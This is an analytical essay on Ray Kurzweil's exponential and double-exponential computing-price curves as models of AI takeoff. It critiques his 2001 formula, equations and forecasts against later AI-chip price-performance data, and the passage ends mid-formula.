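# Kurzweil's exponential curves as models of AI takeoff

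## What do Kurzweil's graphs show, and what do they predict?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist, has published technology forecasts since the 1980s. His best-known graph shows how much computing $1,000 has bought at different dates since about 1900. He extends the curve through the twenty-first century, past the point where $1,000 buys as much computing as he thinks a human brain performs. Further along the curve, he predicts a period of technological change so fast that it ruptures human history, which he calls the Singularity. Curves like this are one way to picture an AI takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level.

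How much we can conclude from such a graph depends on its shape, which is easy to misjudge because the vertical axis is logarithmic.

### Reading a logarithmic axis

Suppose $1,000 buys a machine that can do one million calculations per second, and the speed that $1,000 buys doubles every two years. After ten years it is 32 million calculations per second, after twenty about a billion, and after forty about a trillion. This growth is exponential because the quantity grows by a constant factor in each equal period. The time it takes to double, here two years, is called the doubling time, and it stays constant under exponential growth.

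Such numbers are hard to read on an ordinary axis. On a chart tall enough to show year forty, the value for year twenty sits at a thousandth of the full height, barely above zero. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal multiplications, so the step from a million to a billion takes up as much room as the step from a billion to a trillion. Exponential growth then becomes a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

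Super-exponential growth, whose doubling times shrink towards zero, curves upwards even on a logarithmic axis. One variety is the double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. On a logarithmic axis it looks like a plain exponential on an ordinary axis, and it has a finite value at every date. A hyperbola also curves upwards, but it becomes vertical at a fixed date and has no value beyond it. An S-curve (logistic growth) starts out straight, then levels off at a ceiling. A straight line fits a short early stretch of any of these curves fairly well, which is one reason people can argue for so long about the same data.

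### The graph of 2001

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the price-performance of 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century, meaning the speed of each per $1,000 in constant dollars. Kurzweil preferred this measure to a count of transistors because it also reflects improvements in the design of the whole machine, such as pipelining, where a processor starts one instruction before it has finished the previous one.

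The machines fall into five successive kinds of hardware, which Kurzweil calls paradigms. The first were the electromechanical calculators used in the 1890 US census. Next came relay machines like those British codebreakers used in the Second World War, and then vacuum-tube computers like the one the broadcaster CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election. The fourth kind was the transistor machines used in the first space launches, and the fifth is the integrated circuits that run personal computers. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 24 months, covers only the integrated circuits. Kurzweil sees it as the latest part of a trend that began long before chips existed.

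Kurzweil was surprised that the points curved upwards on a logarithmic axis instead of forming a straight line. He says computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. A ten-thousandfold increase takes about forty years at the first rate and a little over thirteen at the last. Because the doubling time shrinks, he calls the growth double exponential.

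Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, plotted much the same curves before Kurzweil. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in 1974 he charted the price of a transistor, which had fallen from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. In the mid-1980s, for his book *Mind Children*, he plotted the falling cost of computing and extrapolated it to a machine with the power of a brain. His fullest version, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998), appeared three years before Kurzweil's essay. It plotted 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 on a logarithmic scale and found a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940, a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, and even faster growth after that. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* gives his doubling times as two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s, and one year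 in the 1990s.

The two graphs are not fully independent confirmations of the upward bend. The source lists for the 2005 version of Kurzweil's chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, and the version that extends into the future, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, both include Moravec's data file and *Mind Children*.

### The brain lines and the dates

Kurzweil turns the curve into a forecast by extending it to two fixed levels, the computing power of one human brain and that of the whole human race. He estimates that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2×10^16 calculations per second. He counts the human race as ten billion brains, which together perform 2×10^26. He then forecasts when $1,000 will buy each level of computing power, and later when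 one cent will.

| Computing power | Price | Year | Years since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain | $1,000 | 2023 | |
| One human brain | one cent | 2037 | 14 |
| All human brains | $1,000 | 2049 | 12 |
| All human brains | one cent | 2059 | 10 |

Each row requires a hundred thousand times more computing per dollar than the row above it, so the shrinking intervals in the last column come entirely from the upward bend. The implied doubling time falls from about ten months to about seven. If it instead held steady at one year from 2023 onwards, $1,000 would buy the human race's worth of computing around 2056, and one cent would buy it around 2073.

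Kurzweil remarks that even an error of orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's computing power would shift his dates by relatively few years, and the arithmetic supports this. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, scaled up from the computing needed to imitate the retina and estimated 10^14 instructions per second for a whole brain, 200 times lower than Kurzweil's number. If computing power doubles every year, a factor of 200 shifts the date by less than eight years. Moravec expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s, close to Kurzweil's date.

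The forecasts depend heavily on the slope of the curve. A hundred-thousandfold gain takes 14 years at the pace that Kurzweil's first two dates imply, but 33 years at one doubling every two years. Anyone attacking or defending these forecasts should therefore spend more time on doubling times than on neurons.

The twentieth-century points and the twenty-first-century line on Kurzweil's curve also do not measure quite the same thing. From 2000 onwards, he switches from pricing ordinary processor instructions to pricing the simpler calculations that a neural network (a program loosely modelled on connected neurons) performs at its connections. He assumes these are at least 100 times cheaper, and that a 100-fold improvement takes about six years. Using the older unit would therefore move his 2023 date up to six years later.

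All four dates concern hardware. Kurzweil says that hardware of this capacity is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. In 2001 he expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain.

People now associate Kurzweil with two other dates: 2029 for human-level AI, software included, and 2045 for the Singularity. The publisher's description of *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) traces the 2029 forecast to his books of 1999 and 2005. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, in *„Profetul” singularității*, traces 2045 to the 2005 book and reports that the 2024 book keeps both dates.

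Kurzweil has kept both dates since. In June 2024 he told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that he saw no reason to change 2029, though he thought human-level AI would probably come sooner, and that he was "sticking with" 2045. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) describes him telling an MIT audience in October 2025 that by 2045 people would have fully merged with AI and their intelligence would expand a millionfold. In September 2026 the Hungarian site ma.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* that he still held to 2029.

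His description of the curve, however, has changed. In the Science Friday interview he called the growth of computing "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", with the same proportional gain every year for 81 years. In 2001 the surprising finding was that the line was not straight. The newer chart covers a later period and presumably other machines, but both periods include the second half of the twentieth century, and the two descriptions conflict over whether the doubling time shrank during those decades. A straight line would still eventually reach the level of the brain, but without the shortening intervals behind the 2049 and 2059 predictions.

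### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives the curve from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he applies to both biological evolution and technology. He argues that each stage of such a process produces more capable methods, which are then used to make the next stage. Engineers, for example, use existing computers to design new ones. According to Kurzweil, this feedback makes progress grow at least exponentially. He adds a second feedback, in which a technology attracts more money and effort as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself increases. His equations express both feedbacks.

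Kurzweil accepts the objection that exponential growth in any single technology eventually reaches a limit, just as rabbits newly arrived in Australia multiply until they run short of food. He says each paradigm follows an S-curve, and in 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 at the latest, when the features on a flat chip would be only a few atoms wide. But he expects a new paradigm to take over as the old one flattens, so that the successive S-curves together form one continuing rise.

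In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil argues that as a technology matures, pressure builds for a replacement and research money goes towards it, and that by the time the old method nears its limit, the new one already works in some niche. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still maintain the vacuum. By then, transistors had a solid market in portable radios. For the sixth paradigm, he proposed three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

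The four transitions between five paradigms form a real pattern, and the explanation based on research money is sensible, but four is a rather small sample from which to infer a law. Successive S-curves also do not automatically add up to an exponential. For the overall line to stay straight on a logarithmic axis, each new technology has to arrive on time and raise the ceiling by a factor in proportion to the years it lasts. For the line to bend upwards, the successors have to do better than that repeatedly. Kurzweil wrote in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) that anyone extending such a line must check that the paradigms to support it are available and will not saturate. He also thinks growth will reach a limit, because matter and energy can support only so much computation, but in his models this becomes an issue only after this century.

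Kurzweil also extends the law well beyond computers. He says the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. One can reproduce this figure by assuming that progress throughout each decade runs at the rate reached at its end. If the rate instead rises smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000 years, though the difference hardly matters for his purpose. The larger problem is that nobody has a unit for progress in general, whereas one can look up calculations per second per dollar.

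### A steep curve with no knee

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function becomes infinite. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives the example of 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. A hyperbolic growth curve likewise reaches infinity at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil describes the Singularity as the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth and adds that "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". The curve has no mathematical break, so the Singularity is a rupture only for human observers who can't keep up. His 2006 reply compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outsider cannot see, rather than to the infinite density at the centre.

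If the curve is smooth everywhere, Kurzweil has to explain why one stretch of it is special. In his 2005 book he wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and, soon after, explosive. He marked the knee on a chart with linear axes. The blogger amitp (2005) objected that exponential curves do not have knees.

The objection is correct. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, a chart of it on ordinary axes up to year 10 looks flat until about year 3, when the quantity is still under 1% of the chart's height, and seems to turn sharply upwards around year 7 or 8. If the chart runs to year 20 instead, the curve looks flat until about year 13 and seems to turn around year 17 or 18. Year 10, the top of the first chart, is now at about a thousandth of the height. The growth is the same in both charts, and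 since 2^(t+10) equals 1,024 × 2^t, moving ten years along the curve has the same effect as relabelling the vertical axis. The apparent bend therefore depends on where the chart ends, and it always appears shortly before the right-hand edge.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly built a wider argument on this in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). If the Singularity is the near-vertical part of an exponential, it appears at whatever end date one picks, and people at any point along the curve would have seen it just ahead of them. A double exponential bends upwards even on a logarithmic axis, but the bend has the shape of a plain exponential, so its apparent knee also moves with the edge of the chart. Of these curves, only a hyperbola has a special date that doesn't depend on the chart, because it goes to infinity at a finite time.

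Kelly's argument was weaker when he extended it to another of Kurzweil's charts. That chart plots the age of milestones in biological and human history against the gap before the next milestone, with both axes logarithmic, and the milestones fall near a straight line. The blogger Kevin Drum had continued the line to the present day, which seemed to place the Singularity in the present. Kurzweil correctly called the extension "utterly invalid" because the time axis is logarithmic too. When years before the present are plotted on a logarithmic scale, the milestones appear to converge on the present, whatever year that is. As Kelly says, Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found everything converging on 1800. But this also means the chart cannot support any particular date for the Singularity, and Kurzweil claims only that it shows acceleration.

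Kurzweil conceded the point about the knee, agreeing that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but he argued that its consequences differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, a few thousand scientists took an interest. Three doublings from 10 million to 80 million changed the world, though the two stretches look identical on a logarithmic plot.

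This is a different and better argument than the knee. In his book, Kurzweil tells of a lake owner who goes on holiday while lily pads cover less than 1% of the water and returns a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered. The lake does have a critical week, but the lake's size determines when it comes, and the lilies' growth curve would look the same in a lake ten times larger. In the same way, the dates on Kurzweil's graph come from the horizontal lines. Crossing the line for the human brain matters a great deal if machines transform the world once they match a brain in calculations per second, but not otherwise, however steep the curve is.

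Kelly reposted his essay twenty years later and still called the technological singularity an illusion. A reader replied that a system on a smooth curve can still cross a threshold where the rules change, as in a phase transition. Kelly agreed, admitted that he had conflated the two ideas, and wrote that such a transition could come "any day now".

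## How does Kurzweil derive the curve, and does the derivation hold?

The 2001 essay supports its graph with a small mathematical model and a formula. In the model, better computers help people design still better ones. The formula is fitted to the twentieth-century machines and produces the forecast dates. The model is meant to explain the formula's shape.

### Computers that help to design computers

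The model has three variables: V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V:

V = c1·W

dW/dt = c2·V

Substituting the first line into the second gives dW/dt = c1·c2·W. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so

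W = W0·e^(c1·c2·t)

where W0 is the knowledge at the start. If c1·c2 is 0.35 per year, knowledge and computing power both double about every two years. This is an ordinary Moore's law, with no upward bend on a logarithmic axis.

The equations appear in this form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book of that year. The 2001 version is looser and has two minor errors. It defines W as the accumulated total of V since time zero, with no starting stock. Taken literally, this means that a world with no knowledge builds no computers, learns nothing and stays at zero. It also places the constants C1 and C2 in front of the exponential, where they would change only the height of the curve, although they should set its growth rate.

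### Growing budgets and a slip in the algebra

To get the bend, Kurzweil adds spending. N is total expenditure on computation, which he assumes grows exponentially at some rate n. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N·V, the amount of computing bought times the power of each unit. With the constants gathered into a single c,

dW/dt = c·e^(nt)·W

Dividing both sides by W shows that knowledge grows at the proportional rate c·e^(nt), so the growth rate rises exactly as fast as spending does. Whenever spending doubles, the doubling time of computing power halves. Adding up that growth rate from time zero gives the solution:

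W = W0·exp[(c/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]

This solution has an exponential inside an exponential, so it is a double exponential, as Kurzweil claims. But the essay prints a different solution, a constant times (C3^(C6·t))^(C7·t). Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so this simplifies to a constant times C3^(C6·C7·t²). It also curves upwards on a logarithmic axis, but increasingly less sharply than a double exponential, because its growth rate rises by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage.

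Kurzweil's doubling times lead to different forecasts depending on whether the growth rate is assumed to rise linearly or exponentially. He reports that computing power doubled every three years around 1930 and every year around 2000, so the rate rose from a third of a doubling per year to one. Computing power will double about every seven months in 2070 if the rate rises by the same amount over the next 70 years, or every four months if the rate triples again.

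*Discovering a Regularity* (2019), which looks for a long-run law in 800 years of small-arms technology, treats the double exponential and the t-squared version as separate models and calls the latter a "quadratic exponential". In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg restates Kurzweil's model, gives the solution as exp(Ct²), and repeats the slip of calling it double exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives the correct form. Kurzweil's 2001 conclusion therefore still holds, though his printed algebra does not lead to it.

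### The formula behind the dates

The fitted formula in the 2001 essay is separate from this derivation. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log10(S) = 6.00·(20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

In 1900 the exponent is zero and the right-hand side is 6 − 11 = −5, which corresponds to one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 the right-hand side is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The first term grows 3.4-fold each century, and because it is part of a logarithm, S grows double exponentially. The slope of that logarithm determines the doubling times.

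| Year | log10(S) | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.0 | 49 |
| 1950 | 0.1 | 27 |
| 2000 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| 2023 | 16.0 | 10.9 |
| 2026 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 2045 | 24.4 | 8.3 |

The formula reaches Kurzweil's figure for one human brain, 2×10^16, in late 2023 and his figure for the human race in 2049, which matches his published dates. Its growth is slightly slower than he described in 2001, when he wrote that computing power per dollar was already doubling every year. Under the formula, the doubling time doesn't fall to one year until 2015.

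How much the curve bends depends on the last constant, 11.00, for which Kurzweil gives no margin of error. If we replace it with 20 and adjust the other two constants so that the curve still passes through the same points in 1900 and 2000, the new curve is about nine times higher in 1950 and nearly 40,000 times lower in 2045. On the new curve, $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing in 2031 and the human race's worth in 2067. A straight line through the same two points on a logarithmic scale, which doubles every 25 months, is still just short of one brain's worth of computing for $1,000 in 2045. So a disagreement of one order of magnitude about mid-twentieth-century machines can move the later forecasts by decades.

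Like Kurzweil, *What Next?*, a list of research goals for information technology, finds that progress seems to be accelerating, but it describes the history as three separate growth curves. In the first, covering 1890 to 1960, performance per dollar doubled every seven years, whereas Kurzweil has it doubling every three years for most of that period. Three curves, each with a constant doubling time, give no reason to expect smooth, continuing acceleration, since any further acceleration would require a fourth curve with a shorter doubling time. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) calls Kurzweil a "master" of exponential, double exponential and singular plots and warns readers to watch for data selection in them.

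### The model needs the wrong amount of spending

The formula has the same mathematical shape as the corrected solution of the model, but that alone does not confirm the theory. In the model, the growth rate of computing power rises because spending rises, and at the same rate. The growth rate in the fitted formula rises 3.4-fold per century, so if the model is right, spending on computation must also have risen 3.4-fold over the twentieth century, or about 1.2% a year.

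Spending on computation must have grown far faster than the 1.2% a year the fit allows. In 2005 *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* put the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year. Working backwards at 1.2% a year gives nearly $280 billion for 1900, when the machines on Kurzweil's chart were electromechanical tabulators counting the US census. If spending had grown even a thousandfold over the century, then under the model the doubling time would have fallen from four years to a day and a half.

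One could repair the equation by assuming strong diminishing returns to research, so that extra spending counts for much less than proportionally. Kurzweil's model leaves out these diminishing returns, and adding them would also change its predictions for the future. As it stands, the model yields a double exponential, but it doesn't explain the one Kurzweil fitted.

The assumption about spending is also weak because the equation for N omits the feedback from cheaper computing to bigger budgets, which is part of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. In the equation, spending depends only on the date, so it would grow at the same rate even if computers had stopped improving in 1950. In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil defends exponential spending by arguing that technology's growing power makes the economy grow exponentially, and that the economy "snaps back" to its old path after recessions,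 including the Great Depression. But if technology drives the economy, N should depend on W.

Sandberg asks why spending doesn't depend on knowledge in the model, and points out that with positive feedback from knowledge to spending, the model would have a finite-time singularity. In Kurzweil's equations, if spending N grows as any positive power of knowledge W, then dW/dt is proportional to W raised to a power above 1, and W reaches infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil's verbal argument includes this feedback and so implies faster growth than his equations, which keep W finite by making spending a fixed function of time.

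### A law that needs exact proportionality

The first assumption, V = c1·W, has a similar effect. Kurzweil calls it conservative because the gains from separate innovations usually multiply. For example, better transistor manufacturing, more efficient wiring and processor innovations such as pipelining each improve a computer by some factor, and the total improvement is the product of those factors.

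Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, took the multiplication literally and set V = e^W, so that each addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computing power (V). A constant number of people adding to knowledge at a steady pace would then produce Moore's law without any help from computers. A straight line on Kurzweil's graph is therefore not evidence that his feedback loop exists. When Moravec instead let computers generate the knowledge, as in Kurzweil's second equation, V went to infinity in a finite time.

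Moravec thought V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. He repeatedly weakened the link between knowledge (W) and computing power (V), and still got a singularity each time until he reached V = W, which gave exponential growth. In general, if dA/dt = kA^p, where A is whatever is growing and p is the growth exponent, growth is exponential only when p is exactly 1. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that the singularity moves further away as p falls toward 1 but never disappears while p stays above 1. If computing power starts out doubling every year, the singularity is about 14 years away for p = 1.1 and about 144 years away for p = 1.01.

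Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" solution for this reason, as Toby Ord (2026), an Oxford researcher, notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Kurzweil's double exponential also requires an exact value. If spending grows exponentially and independently, p = 1 gives a double exponential and any higher value gives a singularity. Any lower value eventually gives a plain exponential, because knowledge then adds too little to its own growth to keep shortening the doubling time. A plain exponential is the straight line on a logarithmic graph that Kurzweil described in 2024. His double exponential of 2001 therefore depends on two proportionalities, knowledge to power and power to new knowledge, whose exponents must multiply to exactly 1. He gives reasons to think each link is at least proportional, but none to think they are exactly proportional.

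He was aware of the problem. The 2005 appendix shows that dW/dt = W² leads to a singularity, as does any power above 1, and then offers a second derivation of the double exponential:

dW/dt = W + W·ln W

Kurzweil bases the logarithm on an argument about the value of networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed that a network's value grows as the square of its number of users. Kurzweil considers this overstated, since the internet would not become twice as valuable to him if it doubled in size. He assumes that its value to each user grows as the logarithm of the number of users, so the total grows as n·log n. The solution is a double exponential with no singularity. The appendix gives it as exp(e^t), which is another small error. Starting from W = 1, the solution is exp(e^t − 1), as Moravec has it.

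This derivation has some independent support. Ord arrived at the A·log A form by supposing that each AI researcher benefits a little from the size of the whole research population, before learning that Kurzweil had made the same argument. He considers the form plausible, but says that the range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow in equations of this kind, and that duplicated effort or ideas becoming harder to find could easily push growth out of it. Whether the logarithm or Metcalfe's square is closer to the truth also matters a great deal, because the square gives infinite knowledge at a finite date.

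Kurzweil prefers the logarithm mainly because finite matter and energy can't plausibly hold infinite knowledge. This is true, but the limit doesn't help him choose an equation for the period before growth reaches it. A double exponential also passes every finite limit, just a little later, and nobody rejects it as a description of the twentieth century for that reason. A hyperbola could likewise fit for a long time before something stopped the growth. The physical limit implies only that the true curve must eventually depart from all of these equations.

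### Computation as a stand-in for research

The remaining assumption is that new knowledge arrives in proportion to computing power. Kurzweil's evidence is how computer design has changed. On the website Edge, he recalled that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and assembled them with screwdrivers, whereas designers now choose some high-level parameters and software works out twelve levels of intermediate design. No engineer could lay out a modern processor by hand, so computation clearly contributes to knowledge about computers. But the model requires the much stronger claim that a thousand times more computing yields knowledge a thousand times faster.

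Kurzweil's equations require knowledge, W, to keep pace with hardware. Nobody has a direct measure of W, and the indirect ones don't favour that claim. *What Next?* reports that the field's scientific literature was doubling every five years while hardware doubled every 18 months. At those rates, 15 years would bring eight times as many papers and about a thousand times as much computing. The number of papers is a poor measure of knowledge, though, because one good paper can be worth a hundred others.

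Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how computing power affected performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It accounted for between 49% and 94% of the improvement in each field, which supports Kurzweil's belief that it matters. But linear gains in performance took exponential increases in computing power. If knowledge of computer design responded in the same way, dW/dt would be proportional to the logarithm of V, and Kurzweil's first model would produce growth only slightly faster than linear. The comparison is imperfect, since none of the five fields is chip design and a chess score isn't a quantity of knowledge. Still, it is direct evidence about how results respond to computing power, and Kurzweil supplies no comparable measurement to show that dW/dt is proportional to V.

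In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one participant objected that processors had become vastly faster over the century without much increase in the rate of progress. Another replied that computers might still have been too weak to contribute significantly, and suggested comparing the world's total computing power with its total human brainpower. On that view, progress depended almost entirely on people in the years Kurzweil's data cover, and machines will provide most of the combined total within a few decades.

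### No variable for the researcher

Kurzweil's equations cannot represent that change because they have no variable for who does the research. World knowledge grows in proportion to N·V, whether V belongs to a tabulating machine or to a machine that can do its designers' jobs. The equations include neither the number of human researchers nor the speed at which they think. The formula stays the same when the fitted curve crosses the level of the human brain in 2023. The brain's capacity is only a horizontal line added to the graph after the curve is drawn.

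Kurzweil's model omits human researchers, and there are two ways to interpret this. Computation may have been the real source of progress all along, so that replacing the remaining humans makes little difference. Knowledge should then have followed computing power closely even when computers were primitive, but there is little evidence that it did. Alternatively, V, the variable for computing power, may be a proxy for a growing body of human researchers and their tools. In that case, the fit describes a world where people set the pace, and the data don't justify extending it beyond human-level AI. *Can Intelligence Explode?* distinguishes between computing speed that doubles every two years, every two years of work, and every two subjective years of work. These are roughly equivalent for human researchers, whose brains run at a fixed speed. For researchers running on the computers they are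 improving, two subjective years take less and less calendar time.

Kurzweil writes as if smarter, faster researchers would greatly speed up progress. In the 2001 essay he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium. In *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), essays reissued for the fifteenth anniversary of his book, he expects technology to keep accelerating "when the technology itself takes full control of its own progression". His formula doesn't include such a takeover. In it, the computing that $1,000 buys grows from about one human brain's worth in 2023 to some 200 million times as much in 2045, but the growth rate of computing power rises by less than a third over that period.

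## How have extrapolated growth curves fared?

Kurzweil published his formula in 2001, so it can now be compared with a quarter-century of later hardware. The formula gives 10^16.0 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 and 10^17.0 in 2026. Real chips fell far short of both figures, and the gap is widening.

### The formula against chips on sale

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Chips work at different numerical precisions, so Epoch multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Dividing the result by eight converts it to 8-bit operations. Neural networks often run at 8-bit precision, so this unit suits the cheap neural-network calculations that Kurzweil assumed from 2000 onwards. Epoch uses the price the chip's owner paid for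 the bare card or module, in constant 2025 dollars.

| Hardware | Date | 8-bit operations per second per $1,000 | Formula | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | early 2023 | 6.1×10^13 | 10^16.0 | 160 times |
| Average AI chip sold | early 2023 | 7.0×10^13 | 10^16.0 | 140 times |
| Nvidia GB200 | late 2024 | 1.3×10^14 | 10^16.7 | 380 times |
| Average AI chip sold | late 2025 | 1.75×10^14 | 10^17.0 | 570 times |
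| Google TPU v6e | late 2025 | 4.5×10^14 | 10^17.0 | 220 times |

Google's chip looks cheap partly because Google designs it for its own use and pays only the procurement cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

US consumer prices have nearly doubled since 2000, so measuring in the dollars of Kurzweil's essay would shrink these gaps to a little over half their size. Using gaming cards would also narrow the gaps, because they do more arithmetic per dollar. By Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 4090, launched in late 2022 at $1,599, peaks at about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 4×10^14 per $1,000. That is still about one twenty-fifth of the formula's 2023 value. On the other hand, all these figures are peak speeds for a card alone, whereas Kurzweil's twentieth-century points were for whole machines.

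A plain exponential would have done much better than the formula. An exponential through the formula's values for 1900 and 2000 reaches 10^13.1 in 2026, about 13 times below the average AI chip, while the formula itself is 570 times above it. Even if the doubling time had stayed at the 14.5 months that the formula gives for 2000, the prediction would have been about 45 times too high.

Epoch AI finds that price-performance grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which means a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Kurzweil's formula gives a doubling time of eleven months in 2023, and last gave one as long as 1.7 years around 1972. Epoch AI's estimate covers only three years, and growth was uneven. Price-performance barely rose until mid-2024, then grew at a rate of roughly one doubling per year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market.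 But the doubling time is also about 1.7 years over the longer period from Nvidia's P100 of 2016 to its GB300 of 2025, which is about 37 times more cost-effective. An earlier Epoch AI dataset of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 shows slower growth, with a doubling every 2.5 years overall and every 2.07 years for the models that machine-learning researchers used.

Kurzweil's own recent figures also fall short of his formula. The chart in his 2024 book plots the best machines from 1939 to 2023 by calculations per second per constant 2023 dollar, and he calls the result a "roughly straight line". In The Singju Post's transcript of his 2024 TED talk, he puts the first point at 0.000007 and the last, a Google computer, at 130 billion, then adds a newer Nvidia chip at half a trillion. Converted to calculations per second per $1,000, the Google and Nvidia figures are below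 the 2001 formula's values by factors of about 80 and 45. Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, an interview with him, gives the same endpoints and describes the rise as 20 quadrillion-fold.

The book also states that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. Combining this with the endpoints shows how much the trend bent:

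| Period | Doubling time from Kurzweil's 2024 figures | Doubling time from his 2001 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–2005 | 19.5 months | 20 months |
| 2005–2023 | 16 months | 12 months |

Kurzweil's double-exponential formula fit the data up to about the time he published it. After that, growth sped up slightly at most, and even that may come from a change of hardware. Around 2005 the best value was an ordinary processor, and by 2023 it was a chip specialised for low-precision arithmetic. That switch can raise computation per dollar a great deal, but only once. The later data fit a plain exponential instead, with a doubling time between 16 months and two and a half years, depending on which chips one counts.

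Recent spending on AI chips also tests the model behind the curve. Epoch AI's sales figures add up to about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Under Kurzweil's equations, this sixteenfold rise should have cut the doubling time by a factor of sixteen. Progress did speed up in the one-year spurt at the end, but by far less than that, and chip designers may need more time to turn revenue into better chips.

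If the average AI chip keeps improving at Epoch's rate, $1,000 will buy the computing power Kurzweil estimated for a human brain in about 2037, fourteen years later than he predicted, and his estimate for the human race in the 2090s. The dates become about 2031 and 2075 if the projection starts from his half-trillion figure for an Nvidia chip and uses his sixteen-month doubling time. Moravec's forecast was more accurate because his estimate for the brain was lower. If one 8-bit operation counts as an instruction, $1,000 worth of the average AI chip passed that estimate between 2023 and 2025, within the decade he had expected.

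### What longer records of technology show

Kurzweil was not alone in finding that twentieth-century computing bent upwards. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, assembled a series on the cost of computing that starts with people calculating by hand. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he found that performance had improved since manual computing by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence for AI forecasting, gives a rate of tenfold every four years for the 1980s and 1990s in its account of his earlier work. That is a doubling every fourteen or fifteen months, slightly faster than Kurzweil's formula for the same decades. (AI Impacts also warns that the vertical axis on one of Nordhaus's graphs seems to be mislabelled, by about seven orders of magnitude. This would not affect the growth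 rates.)

Nordhaus also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. A single jump from slow growth to a faster exponential would make any smooth curve fitted to the whole century bend upwards. But such a jump, like the separate growth curves in *What Next?*, is no reason to expect more bending in the 2020s.

*Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), by Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues, provides the best statistical support for Kurzweil's curve. They tested six historical series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which went back to the nineteenth century, so their findings cover more than computers. In all six, they could reject plain exponential growth at statistically significant levels but could not reject growth with shrinking doubling times. A single sharp break in a series is enough to make a plain exponential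 fail, so the test does not establish that the acceleration was smooth. Nagy and colleagues also asked whether such trends were sustainable, and superexponential growth in computing hardware does not appear to have continued since then.

How wrong should we expect such forecasts to be? Farmer and François Lafond worked this out in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), for technologies whose costs fall exponentially with some noise. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of performance per dollar rises by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock of typical size K. A forecaster estimates the fixed amount from m years of data and extends it τ years ahead. The typical error is then about

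K·√(τ + τ²/m)

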